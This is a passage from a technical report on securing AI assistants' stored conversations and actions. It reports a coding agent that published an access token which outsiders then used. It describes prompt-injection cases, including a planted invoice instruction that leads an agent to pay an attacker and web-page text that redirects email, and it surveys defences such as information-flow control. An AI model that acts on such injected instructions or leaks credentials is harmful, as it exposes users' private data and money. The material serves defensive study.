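A list of destinations does not account for what the assistant sends. Kim and colleagues, who built Flowsh, argue that a fixed list is either insecure or too restrictive, because a request to a public site is normally harmless unless it contains something confidential. Lists also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

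The evidence favours using approval prompts only after other controls. An operator can first remove the actions a task does not need, then restrict the recipients of the remaining actions, and ask the user only about something unusual, such as a message to a new address. As with memory writes, the prompt should come from outside the model and show exactly what will be sent and to whom.

### Lockdown Mode

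OpenAI's Lockdown Mode closes many channels with one setting. OpenAI introduced it on February 13, 2026 for Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts on June 4. The company designed it for a small group of high-risk users, such as executives and security teams, and says most users do not need it. Lockdown Mode stops ChatGPT from downloading files for data analysis, in addition to the limits on browsing, images, research and agent features described earlier.

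The setting's effect on connected apps depends on the account. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, OpenAI blocks live access to outside services and write actions that conflict with the setting's protections. In a managed workspace, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. Users with personal accounts can switch the setting off for a single chat.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* considers the protection worth the lost features for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not guarantee that protection and warns that data may still leave through unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The page-preview bypass mentioned earlier, which The Hacker News reported in November 2026 after OpenAI had fixed it on September 18, shows that testers must examine the whole application, not just the features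 a security setting restricts.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode applies the same limits whatever the user is doing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead lets developers choose which capability to give up for each session. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
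- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work on its own. It needs human approval or another reliable check.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, since property C includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Meta applies it to an email assistant that receives a spam message containing an injection. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real mailbox. To restrict C, the developer could limit outgoing mail to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. It might first research on the open web with no private data, then lose its ability to communicate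 before it opens internal systems.

As with the trifecta, an assistant that keeps a long history can rarely give up A or B, so the developer has to restrict C in most sessions. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that relying on human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". The experiment with dangerous commands supports this objection. Meta accepts that users may confirm warnings blindly and that approval is poorly suited to background work that nobody is watching. The objection has less force if software restricts the recipients and no approval is needed.

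Long-term memory causes a more basic problem. Meta counts the properties within a session and treats a new session as a fresh context window, but a session that loads old memories does not start fresh. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent uses the attacker's text in a payment.

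Two sessions could each pass a Rule of Two check and still complete a theft together. To apply the rule to a long-lived assistant, an operator has to treat any session that loads a memory from an outside source as processing untrustworthy input.

### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control makes these distinctions for individual pieces of data. Software labels each piece with where it came from and who may read it, keeps the labels attached as the assistant works, and checks them before every action. The model cannot change the labels or override the check.

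Suppose Dana asks her assistant to compare her blood test with a medical web page and email a summary to her doctor.

1. **Label the sources.** The software labels the blood test as trusted, with Dana and her doctor as its permitted readers. It labels the web page as untrusted and readable by anyone.
2. **Combine the labels.** The summary draws on both sources, so it is untrusted, because one of them is. Its readers are the people allowed to read *both* sources. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, then R(summary) = R(blood test) ∩ R(web page), which leaves Dana and her doctor.
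3. **Check the action.** The email to the doctor may go, because the doctor is a permitted reader. If the web page contains an instruction to send the summary to another address, the software blocks that email however persuasive the instruction was.
4. **Stop or ask.** The software can refuse the blocked action or show it to the user for a decision.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two basic rules for the check. The confidentiality rule, used in the example, allows data to go only to permitted readers. The integrity rule allows an action with real consequences only if untrusted data did not influence it. An operator can require both rules to be met or accept either one. If either is enough, Dana can send her results to a new specialist on her own initiative, but not after the assistant has read a web page that might have suggested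 sending them there.

A model's output could depend on anything in its context window, so once the assistant reads one web page, the software has to treat everything the assistant does next as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced their rules on an ordinary agent, its completion rate on a set of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Two systems from 2025 reduce this loss by hiding untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. Both use a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

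In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced, the main model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract information from emails or web pages. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and applies a policy to each tool call. Girrens and Wang explain that outside text cannot rewrite the program, because the model that wrote it never sees the results. This also makes CaMeL inflexible. If a user asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in an email, the main model cannot plan the steps because it cannot see the email.

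FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the main model keep planning as results arrive. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, the software stores it and shows the main model only a name for it. The main model can use that name to pass the stored result to a tool or have the quarantined model read it. It can also read the result itself, but the context then becomes untrusted and the rules restrict what the assistant can do next.

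For example, a user might ask FIDES to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the main model sees only that answer. An injection could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and guests, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model. An operator who wants tighter control can also require those details to come from a trusted source.

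Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel, banking and Slack. The FIDES rules cut the number of successful injections from 152, on an unprotected agent, to zero. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers reclassified them after inspection. Fewer tasks were completed with the rules on, as the table further down shows, partly because GPT-4o often misused the stored variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised completion on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so some of this loss should shrink as models improve. The rest comes from the rules themselves, since many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity rule forbids.

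### Labels that last between sessions

A label protects a long-lived assistant only if the software stores it with the data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that memory writes, search results and tool outputs should all have labels, and that without them leakage between sessions becomes the default. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that also keeps a history of what the assistant has disclosed across tasks.

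SPA, by Girrens and Wang, stores results with their labels. For each request, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the software rejects the plan if it would break a rule. When the user returns the next day, the model sees only a description of a stored result, such as "invoice from Acme". The software retrieves the contents, with their original label, only while carrying out the plan. In the invoice example, the attacker's bank account would still be labeled untrusted on Tuesday, so a rule could stop the payment.

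Flowsh extends the method to the command line, where an assistant's code can open many files and websites in a single step. Flowsh cannot reliably predict what a command will do, so it monitors the command as it runs. It records each file the command opens and each server it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds file changes until the command has finished and the check is complete, but it checks network requests before they are sent because they cannot be undone. Flowsh stores a label with each file, so a file that contains text from the web remains untrusted in later sessions, even after a restart.

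### What the protection costs

The table shows attack results and task completion for the three systems. The baselines and models differ, so each row is best read on its own. For FIDES, the baseline is an ordinary unprotected agent; for SPA, it is the same system with its label checks off; and for Flowsh, it is a sandbox that allows everything.

| System and test | Successful attacks with protection | Tasks completed, baseline | Tasks completed, protected |
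|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, four AgentDojo settings | 0 | 70–99% | 41–59% |
| SPA, single requests | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests over time | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Flowsh, office tasks, nobody to approve | 0 of 40 | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Flowsh, office tasks, ideal approver | 0 of 45 | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Flowsh, command-line tasks, nobody to approve | Not tested | 77.9% | 61.8% |
| Flowsh, command-line tasks, ideal approver | Not tested | 77.5% | 67.8% |

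The Flowsh attack test was unusually demanding because the researchers assumed that the attacker controlled all of the model's output as soon as hostile text reached it. All 51 attacks succeeded against the permissive sandbox when nobody was there to approve actions. A result of no successful attacks under this assumption is better evidence than the same result with a fixed set of prompts, because it does not depend on how well the model resists persuasion.

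The losses are mainly in tasks that mix private data with outside text. With nobody to approve actions, Flowsh completed every office task that used only trusted data, and every one that used untrusted but public data. It completed only 6 of 27 runs that combined untrusted data with confidential data. With approvals available, it completed 21 of the 27. An assistant that has access to its user's history and reads the web routinely does such tasks, so its operator should expect losses closer to those in the mixed-data runs than to the averages.

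Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to information-flow control. Earlier studies found a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks, but they compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that would need a person to approve each consequential action in a careful deployment. Information-flow control does better when those approvals are counted. Compared with the permissive sandbox, Flowsh cut approval requests per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2 on office work and from 9.7 to 0.4 on command-line work.

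Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it cut the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can ask the user to mark a piece of text as trusted instead of approving each action, so an email that lists ten tasks needs one approval rather than ten. But if an injection is hidden in the email, the attacker's instructions become trusted too, so the software should show the user the whole text, including anything a normal display would hide.

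The Flowsh results with approvals assume a person who refuses every attack and allows everything else. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that standard. Fewer prompts should help, and in 39 of 45 attack runs Flowsh's first request was about the attack itself. But Kim and colleagues have not tested whether Flowsh's warnings lead real users to better decisions. Tasks also took 17–34% longer with Flowsh and used 17–55% more tokens.

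### Where labels fall short

Once a confidential record enters a task, everything that follows may be labelled confidential, and the software blocks more and more harmless actions. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents that share work. Restricting the sensitive tools to a few agents slowed the spread. Using more agents also slowed it, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented the spread completely. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how labels move through a system but not how often a real assistant would fail.

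Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. *Sightline* (2026) tries to identify which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. None of the 34 attack calls in its test got past an integrity rule. However, it kept the necessary labels in almost all attack cases, but not every one, so an operator who uses it accepts less certainty in return for a more useful assistant. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users remove confidentiality labels wholesale, because whether something should be shared depends on the recipient and the occasion.

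The protection also depends on the quality of the labels and rules. Flowsh gives each website a single label, so it has the same weakness as a list of trusted domains on sites like GitHub, which serve data from many sources. CaMeL needs someone to write a correct policy for every tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a similar system with a formally verified interpreter, reports holes in CaMeL's defences, so even systems designed to enforce fixed rules need independent testing.

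Even with correct labels, FIDES guarantees only that private data does not travel directly to someone who should not have it. An attacker who can see which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, may still learn something from those choices, just as an attacker can from which public page it opens. Costa and colleagues decided against blocking these indirect leaks because doing so would stop the assistant from using almost any public-facing tool after reading private data. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network packets.

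## Protecting transcripts from stolen accounts, devices and exposed databases

Labels and address checks don't stop a thief who copies a transcript from a database, a vendor's server or the user's own disk. Reports of such leaks often confuse exposure, which means an outsider could have read the data, with confirmed loss, which requires evidence that an outsider took a copy. Many of the largest leaks in the news were exposures.

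### Storage left open

302.ai sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through a single service. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could read one of 302.ai's storage folders on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the folder held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, replies and timestamps. Some logs contained home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably typed in themselves. The folder also held about 26,000 compressed archives of conversation summaries and attached files. Some of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, and the manufacturer's customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

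302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews made contact. The researchers found no evidence that anyone malicious had accessed or downloaded the exposed files, but outside researchers can't normally see a company's access records, so someone may still have copied them. In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz discovered a similar lapse at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*.

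Requiring a login does not protect stored conversations if anyone can create an account that gives access to them. Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to several companies' models, stored its data on Firebase, a Google service for app developers. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* explains that outsiders could easily register as "authenticated" users and then read the app's storage. Harry, an independent researcher, could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, and he copied a sample of a million to analyse. The developer, Codeway, fixed the error within hours of his report in January 2026, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, but nobody knows whether someone else had already copied the data. Harry found the same flaw in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested.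 Bondu, which makes an AI toy, had a web portal where anyone with a Gmail account could read more than 50,000 children's chat logs, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026).

The control is private-by-default storage, which rejects every request unless a rule allows it. The rule checks who owns the record, as memory isolation does. An operator can test this by requesting one user's transcript from a new account and then with no account.

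A link that contains an access token can still expose storage that is set to private. A Microsoft employee once published such a link to an internal storage account on GitHub, and its token gave far more access than necessary. The Record's *Microsoft exposed terabytes of data* reports that researchers used it to reach backups of two former employees' computers and their internal messages. Such links should open only one file and expire quickly.

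Exposed logs can be more dangerous than exposed transcripts because they may contain login tokens. Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps, left a server unprotected that held several days of user activity logs, including login tokens. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* notes that an attacker could have used those tokens to take over accounts and read their chat histories. Those histories might have gone back years, much further than the logs.

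### Vendors and staff who can read transcripts

In the autumn of 2026, attackers obtained transcripts from companies that most of the affected users had no direct dealings with. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. In the second, the attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and from there reached datasets belonging to Fireworks' customers.

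One of those customers was Notion, which makes workspace software with a built-in assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) confirms that the stolen data included chat transcripts. Notion had sent them to Fireworks to be classified so that customers could see how they were using AI. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, and they left out the results of tool calls. The text could still contain names or passwords, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into a chat.

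Fireworks had promised Notion by contract that it would keep no data, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Notion learned only during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Notion has since disconnected Fireworks, deleted its data there and switched off the feature.

The security company Dragos found other thefts by planting bait. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing canaries, unique fake secrets that reveal a leak when someone uses them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' prompts, since the same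 systems handled both. This inference is strong, but Dragos has direct evidence only that the bait was stolen.

In the largest of these breaches, the attackers copied every request Dragos sent during several short periods in late October. KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026) adds that these included requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers must have been reading traffic as it arrived. At the other two providers, they also took prompts marked for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering. Zero data retention limits what a thief can later find in storage, but it does not stop an intruder already on the server from copying each prompt as it arrives.

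Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and read the requests they received. Dragos saw people on home internet connections open the secret web addresses in the prompts and try the passwords by hand. A Chinese AI lab's system also fetched addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. An automated fetch does not prove that a person read the prompt, but one of the links appeared in a company chat 24 days later, and six devices opened it within two minutes.

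OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such providers, responded by removing three of them and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by December 1. Customers who had received no notice therefore could not check independently whether they were affected.

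An operator can limit this exposure in several ways:

- **Choose the companies that process the data.** The operator should name the provider that will run the model and avoid a router's default pool. Dragos also advises against reseller marketplaces.
- **Send less.** A vendor that sorts conversations by topic may need only a short extract, with passwords and names removed first.
- **Restrict staff access.** Engineers and support workers should have no permanent access to transcripts. They can request a particular one for a stated reason, with a colleague's approval and an automatic time limit.

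Limits on staff access fail if colleagues approve every request, and they don't cover subcontractors. Automated tools need limits too. At Together AI, another hosting company, a coding agent published an access token while working on a public repository. KIberblick reports that outsiders used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts and search them for credentials.

A coding agent's requests can be especially revealing. Security Arsenal describes a decoy model server that appeared in directories of "free" AI services and soon received a real coding session. The request contained the conversation history, a list of files, folder paths and the tools the agent could run on the developer's computer. The server's operator could also have replied with instructions to run those tools.

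### Stolen logins

When a user signs in, the server gives the browser a token, which the browser sends with each later request. Anyone else who sends the same token can usually read the whole account without a password or a second login step.

A short-lived token expires within minutes or hours, so an old copy from a log or backup is useless. Most services also issue a longer-lived token that is used to get new short-lived ones, and they have to protect it too. A device-bound token works only with a secret key held in the computer's security chip. The server regularly sends the computer a fresh random value to sign with the key, which a thief on another machine cannot do. Binding tokens to devices would greatly reduce the danger of a leak like Vyro's.

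Neither measure would have stopped the attack on ChatGPT that the security company Parameter disclosed in October 2026. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a malicious conversation published through ChatGPT's sharing feature. When another signed-in user opened the link, the attacker's code ran inside that user's session. It could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. The requests came from the victim's own browser, on the right device and with a valid token, so they would have passed both checks.

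The flaw came from combining two features. ChatGPT ran previews of web code in an isolated frame, but a mathematics library that it loaded for graphs accepted messages from that frame without checking the sender. This let the attacker put content on the main page. ChatGPT's content security policy blocked most scripts there but allowed scripts from YouTube, and the attacker could get a YouTube service to return a script they chose. A list of trusted sites had failed in much the same way in Microsoft's SearchLeak case.

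Parameter reported the flaw on October 18, and OpenAI fixed it on October 26, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The researchers tested only their own accounts, so the case shows what an attacker could have taken, not a confirmed loss. OpenAI paid them $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers a bit cheap for something so serious. Check Point told The Hacker News that this flaw and the Lockdown Mode bypass were different vulnerabilities in the same component. OpenAI had fixed the bypass in September, evidently without fixing this flaw.

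A more secure design would show shared conversations on a separate web address where the visitor is not signed in, so malicious code on the page could not retrieve the visitor's private history. Visitors would have to move to the main site to continue the conversation, which is less convenient. The service can also ask users to log in again before a bulk export or a change to the account. It can limit how many old conversations one session can open in an hour, though a patient attacker could still read a few.

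### Share links

Soon after ChatGPT introduced share links in May 2023, Trend Micro warned that users could accidentally disclose confidential information through them. Search engines can make this exposure much worse. In 2025, Google results included ChatGPT conversations whose owners had ticked a box that made the chats discoverable. OpenAI then withdrew the option. Some of those users had probably meant to show the page to only one or two people.

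A service can ask search engines not to list shared pages, and reputable ones comply. It can also make links expire after, say, 30 days unless the user chooses otherwise. Expiry blocks new visitors but does not remove copies that people or web archives have already made. Users should therefore read the whole conversation, including any files and earlier messages, before sharing it, and periodically delete old links.

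Expiry also doesn't help if the link reveals a credential that outlasts the link. mdpsec's *One Public Share Link Unlocks Full Takeover* (2026) describes an AI chat on a major US news site where one share link let a stranger read, alter and delete all of its owner's conversations. The link exposed an internal user identifier that never changed, and the server accepted it as proof of identity. The report doesn't name the site, so its account is hard to confirm, but operators can easily check their own systems for the same mistake. Each link should contain its own random code, and the server should accept that code for one conversation only.

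### Browser extensions

A browser extension with permission to read a site can read the page after the browser has decrypted it, so encrypted connections and well-protected databases don't protect the conversation from it. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* examines an extension that posed as an ad blocker for ChatGPT. The extension labelled a copy of the whole page, including the user's prompts, as an ad report and sent it to a Discord channel.

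A far larger case became public in December 2025, when the security company Koi reported that a free VPN extension, Urban VPN Proxy, and several related extensions were copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. The extensions had about eight million users in total. They intercepted the functions a page uses to exchange data with its server, so they received each message and reply in full. Urban VPN Proxy had a "Featured" badge from Google's store, which did not protect its users. The copying began with an automatic update, so a good reputation at the time of installation did not protect them either.

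Companies can use an allow-list, which lets employees install only extensions that an administrator has approved. This would keep out the fake ad blocker, but not a trusted extension that turns malicious. *Cyberhaven Supply Chain Attack* (Ramanathan, 2025) describes how attackers compromised the genuine Chrome extension of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, in late 2024. Administrators can reduce that risk by delaying updates or by barring all extensions from the assistant's site. A complete bar would also disable password managers and accessibility tools there, so some exceptions may be necessary. These controls don't cover employees who use the assistant on a personal computer.

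### Files on the user's computer

Any malware running under the user's account can read Claude Code's local transcripts, which are unencrypted. Self-hosted assistants such as OpenClaw face the same risk because they also keep their records on the machine that runs them.

Thieves already search for files that belong to AI tools. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who scanned web servers for the configuration and credential files of coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Aider. Over six days the operator took 53 sets of fake Amazon credentials from decoy servers and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried to use them to run an AI model. Red Canary's *AI infrastructure* notes that malicious software packages have also targeted AI command-line tools to collect credentials. In both cases the thieves wanted credentials, and the decoy servers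 held no transcripts. But coding transcripts can also contain passwords, so they would be worth stealing for the same reason.

Encryption protects local logs in a copied folder or an unattended backup, provided the key is stored elsewhere, such as in the operating system's credential store. It protects them much less against malware already running as the user, which may be able to request the key as the assistant does or wait until the assistant opens the log. Some systems make requesting the key harder by releasing it only to the program that created it.

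A developer can also run unfamiliar packages in a sandbox that has no access to the transcript folder. The sandbox takes some setting up, and it has to cover everything the agent installs, including each package's dependencies.

### What encryption stops

Encryption at rest means that data is encrypted while it is stored on a disk. Cloud services usually encrypt data automatically and decrypt it automatically for anyone whose request they accept. Azure, for example, encrypts stored files by default, but anyone can still read the files in a folder if its access settings make it public.

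Storing the keys separately from the data gives more protection. In the usual design, the application encrypts each user's transcripts with a data key unique to that user. A separate key service holds a master key and uses it to encrypt the data keys. To open a transcript, the application sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the request, records it and returns the decrypted key. A thief who copies the database gets only encrypted transcripts and encrypted keys. Destroying every copy of a user's data key also makes all remaining copies of their transcripts unreadable, including those in backups.

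The application is the weak point because it must be able to request keys, so an attacker who controls it can request them too. The key service can slow the theft by limiting how many users' keys it releases an hour. If a service stores histories for a million users and the limit is 10,000 users' keys an hour, copying everything would take at least 100 hours, and an alarm on unusual volume might go off much sooner. The limit has to leave room for normal traffic, so it protects a busy service less.

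With user-held keys, the data key stays on the user's devices, and the provider stores only text it cannot read. The table compares the three arrangements for stored transcripts.

| What the thief does | Automatic disk encryption | Keys in a separate service | User-held keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a disk | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Reads a folder left public | No protection | Protects | Protects |
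| Copies the database with a stolen password | No protection | Protects | Protects |
| Takes over the provider's application | No protection | Slows the theft and records it | Protects everything except conversations in use |
| Signs in as the user on another computer | No protection | No protection | Protects unless the thief also gets the key |
| Runs malware on the user's computer | No protection | No protection | Little protection |
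| Hijacks the assistant through an injection | No protection | No protection | No protection for text the assistant can open |

With user-held keys, the provider's servers can't search old conversations or build memories from them in the background unless the user's device temporarily supplies the key. Otherwise, the device has to do that work itself. Someone who loses every device and has no recovery key loses the whole history. A provider-run recovery service would prevent this but could give the provider, or someone who breaks into it, a way to obtain the key. Businesses sometimes choose a compromise in which the customer manages the master key and can withdraw it. The provider can still read conversations while the key is available, and some features may stop working, as search over past chats does in Claude.

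### Processing text the provider cannot see

The model needs readable text to answer, no matter who holds the encryption key. An administrator or intruder with enough control over the server can therefore ordinarily read the conversation in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using special processors that isolate a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.

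1. The server starts the model inside the isolated area, and the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The user's app compares the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts. If they match, it encrypts the conversation so that only the isolated program can open it.
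4. The program decrypts the text, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves the isolated area.

Combined with user-held keys, this lets an assistant use a long history without giving the provider's staff routine access to it. The user still has to trust the chipmaker and the program. A fingerprint confirms which software is running but doesn't show whether it is safe, so independent experts need to be able to inspect the code. Attackers have also found ways to extract secrets from isolated memory by observing a processor's timing or power use. An injection can still make a properly isolated assistant send the history out through one of its tools.

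The arrangement can also fail in everyday operation. Phala, a confidential computing company, confirmed that an attacker had taken over one of its model servers and could read requests as the server processed them. KIberblick reports that the server was handling customer traffic without the company's full hardening, and that the affected period ran from October 21 to November 8, 2026. The incident is therefore weak evidence against the isolation technology, but it shows why the check in step 3 must happen before every session and the app must refuse to continue if the check fails. The affected requests had come through OpenRouter. When a router sits between the user and the model, the user's app may be unable to check the attestation itself, and the router can read the conversation unless the app has encrypted it for the isolated program.

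Operators also need specialised hardware and a new fingerprint for every software update, and finding faults takes longer. For an assistant that stores recipes and travel plans, separately held keys and tight access rules are probably enough. A service that keeps medical or legal conversations for years has more reason to take on the extra expense and work, since one intrusion could expose every conversation.

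## Reducing what encrypted traffic and response times reveal

Even a provider that encrypts every stored copy and runs its model in isolated memory has to send replies over a network. An observer can infer a topic and sometimes fragments of text from the size and timing of the packets, but cannot copy the stored history from them.

### Why size and timing stay visible

Assistants encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS hides the content of a message but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

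size(encrypted) = size(original) + C

where C is a small constant. If an assistant sent each reply in one piece, an observer would learn little more than its total length. Most assistants stream their replies instead, sending tokens as the model produces them so that the user can start reading at once. When each packet holds one token, an observer who subtracts the constant gets the length of every token in order. "I have an itchy rash" would appear as 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5, counting the space before each word.

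Response times also reveal information because some text is easier to predict. Many providers use speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little compute and has the main model check them together. This makes predictable passages arrive in bursts. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) shows that timing can reveal a conversation's topic and, in more restricted settings, the exact message.

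### The 2024 token-length study

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, reconstructed text from token lengths. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities. For example, "She has a ... and a ..." has at least 795,600 grammatical completions when the missing nouns have four and five letters. The researchers therefore trained a language model on GPT-4's replies to translate lengths into sentences. A second model handled the later sentences, using the guess at the previous sentence as context.

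On 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the method recovered the topic of the first sentence in 54.5% of cases and came very close to the original in 28.9%. First sentences are the easiest because assistants often open with stock phrases. Over whole replies, the rates fell to 38% and 5.5%. The test for recovering a topic was also lenient. One guess counted as a success even though it was about sleep patterns and the original sentence was about alcohol's effect on liver function.

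In tests on captured traffic, the researchers also recovered the topic of the first sentence in 38% of replies from ChatGPT's web app, which then sent tokens one at a time, and in 17.7% of replies from OpenAI's developer interface, which sent them in pairs. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), several providers have since made this attack ineffective by adding padding and grouping tokens.

### Whisper Leak

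McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft took on the easier task of detecting one chosen topic. Their method combines packet sizes and timing, so it can work even when a provider groups tokens. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the research, says the observer could be a government with access to an internet provider, or someone on the same local network or Wi-Fi.

The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained detectors on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20. They did this for 28 models from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek.

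Each detector's score measured how well it found the target conversations without raising false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best detector scored above 97%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82–84%, and lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71%.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI changed their systems in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed piece of a response, and Mistral does something similar. Other providers declined to make changes or did not respond.

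### How often an alarm would be right

A detector that scores well on a balanced test can still raise mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose an observer monitors a million conversations, 100 of which concern the target topic. A detector that finds half of them raises 50 correct alarms. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other 999,900, it adds about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct.

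McDonald and Bar Or project much better results at the same ratio of one in 10,000. For 17 models, every alarm would be correct if the detector were set to find between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. For eight of those models, every alarm would still be correct if the detector were set to find half.

These projections come from a much smaller test, apparently with about 2,350 unrelated conversations. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the detector has to find half the targets instead of a fifth. A single false alarm in a sample of that size would produce that drop, so "100%" seems to mean that there were no false alarms in the sample. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have roughly a 10% chance of the same result. Eight such results make it likely that some of the detectors are better than the one in the example,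 but the result for any single model cannot rule out the 5% figure.

An observer can also gather more evidence by monitoring the same person over time. If people who ask about a topic later return to it, and false alarms occur at random, a second alarm for the same person would raise the probability that they asked about the topic from about 5% to 96%. This is a particular concern for a long-lived assistant, whose users may discuss the same illness or legal dispute for months.

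In Microsoft's test of its own fix on GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the detector's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. This 4.6-point drop may matter more when the topic is rare. For models that scored 90–93% in the main test, at most 1.5% of alarms were projected to be correct when the detector found a fifth of the targets. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical.

That judgement is reasonable for mass surveillance, but less so for an observer who already suspects a particular person. If one in ten of that person's conversations concerned the topic, 98% of the example detector's alarms would be correct.

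### What later studies add

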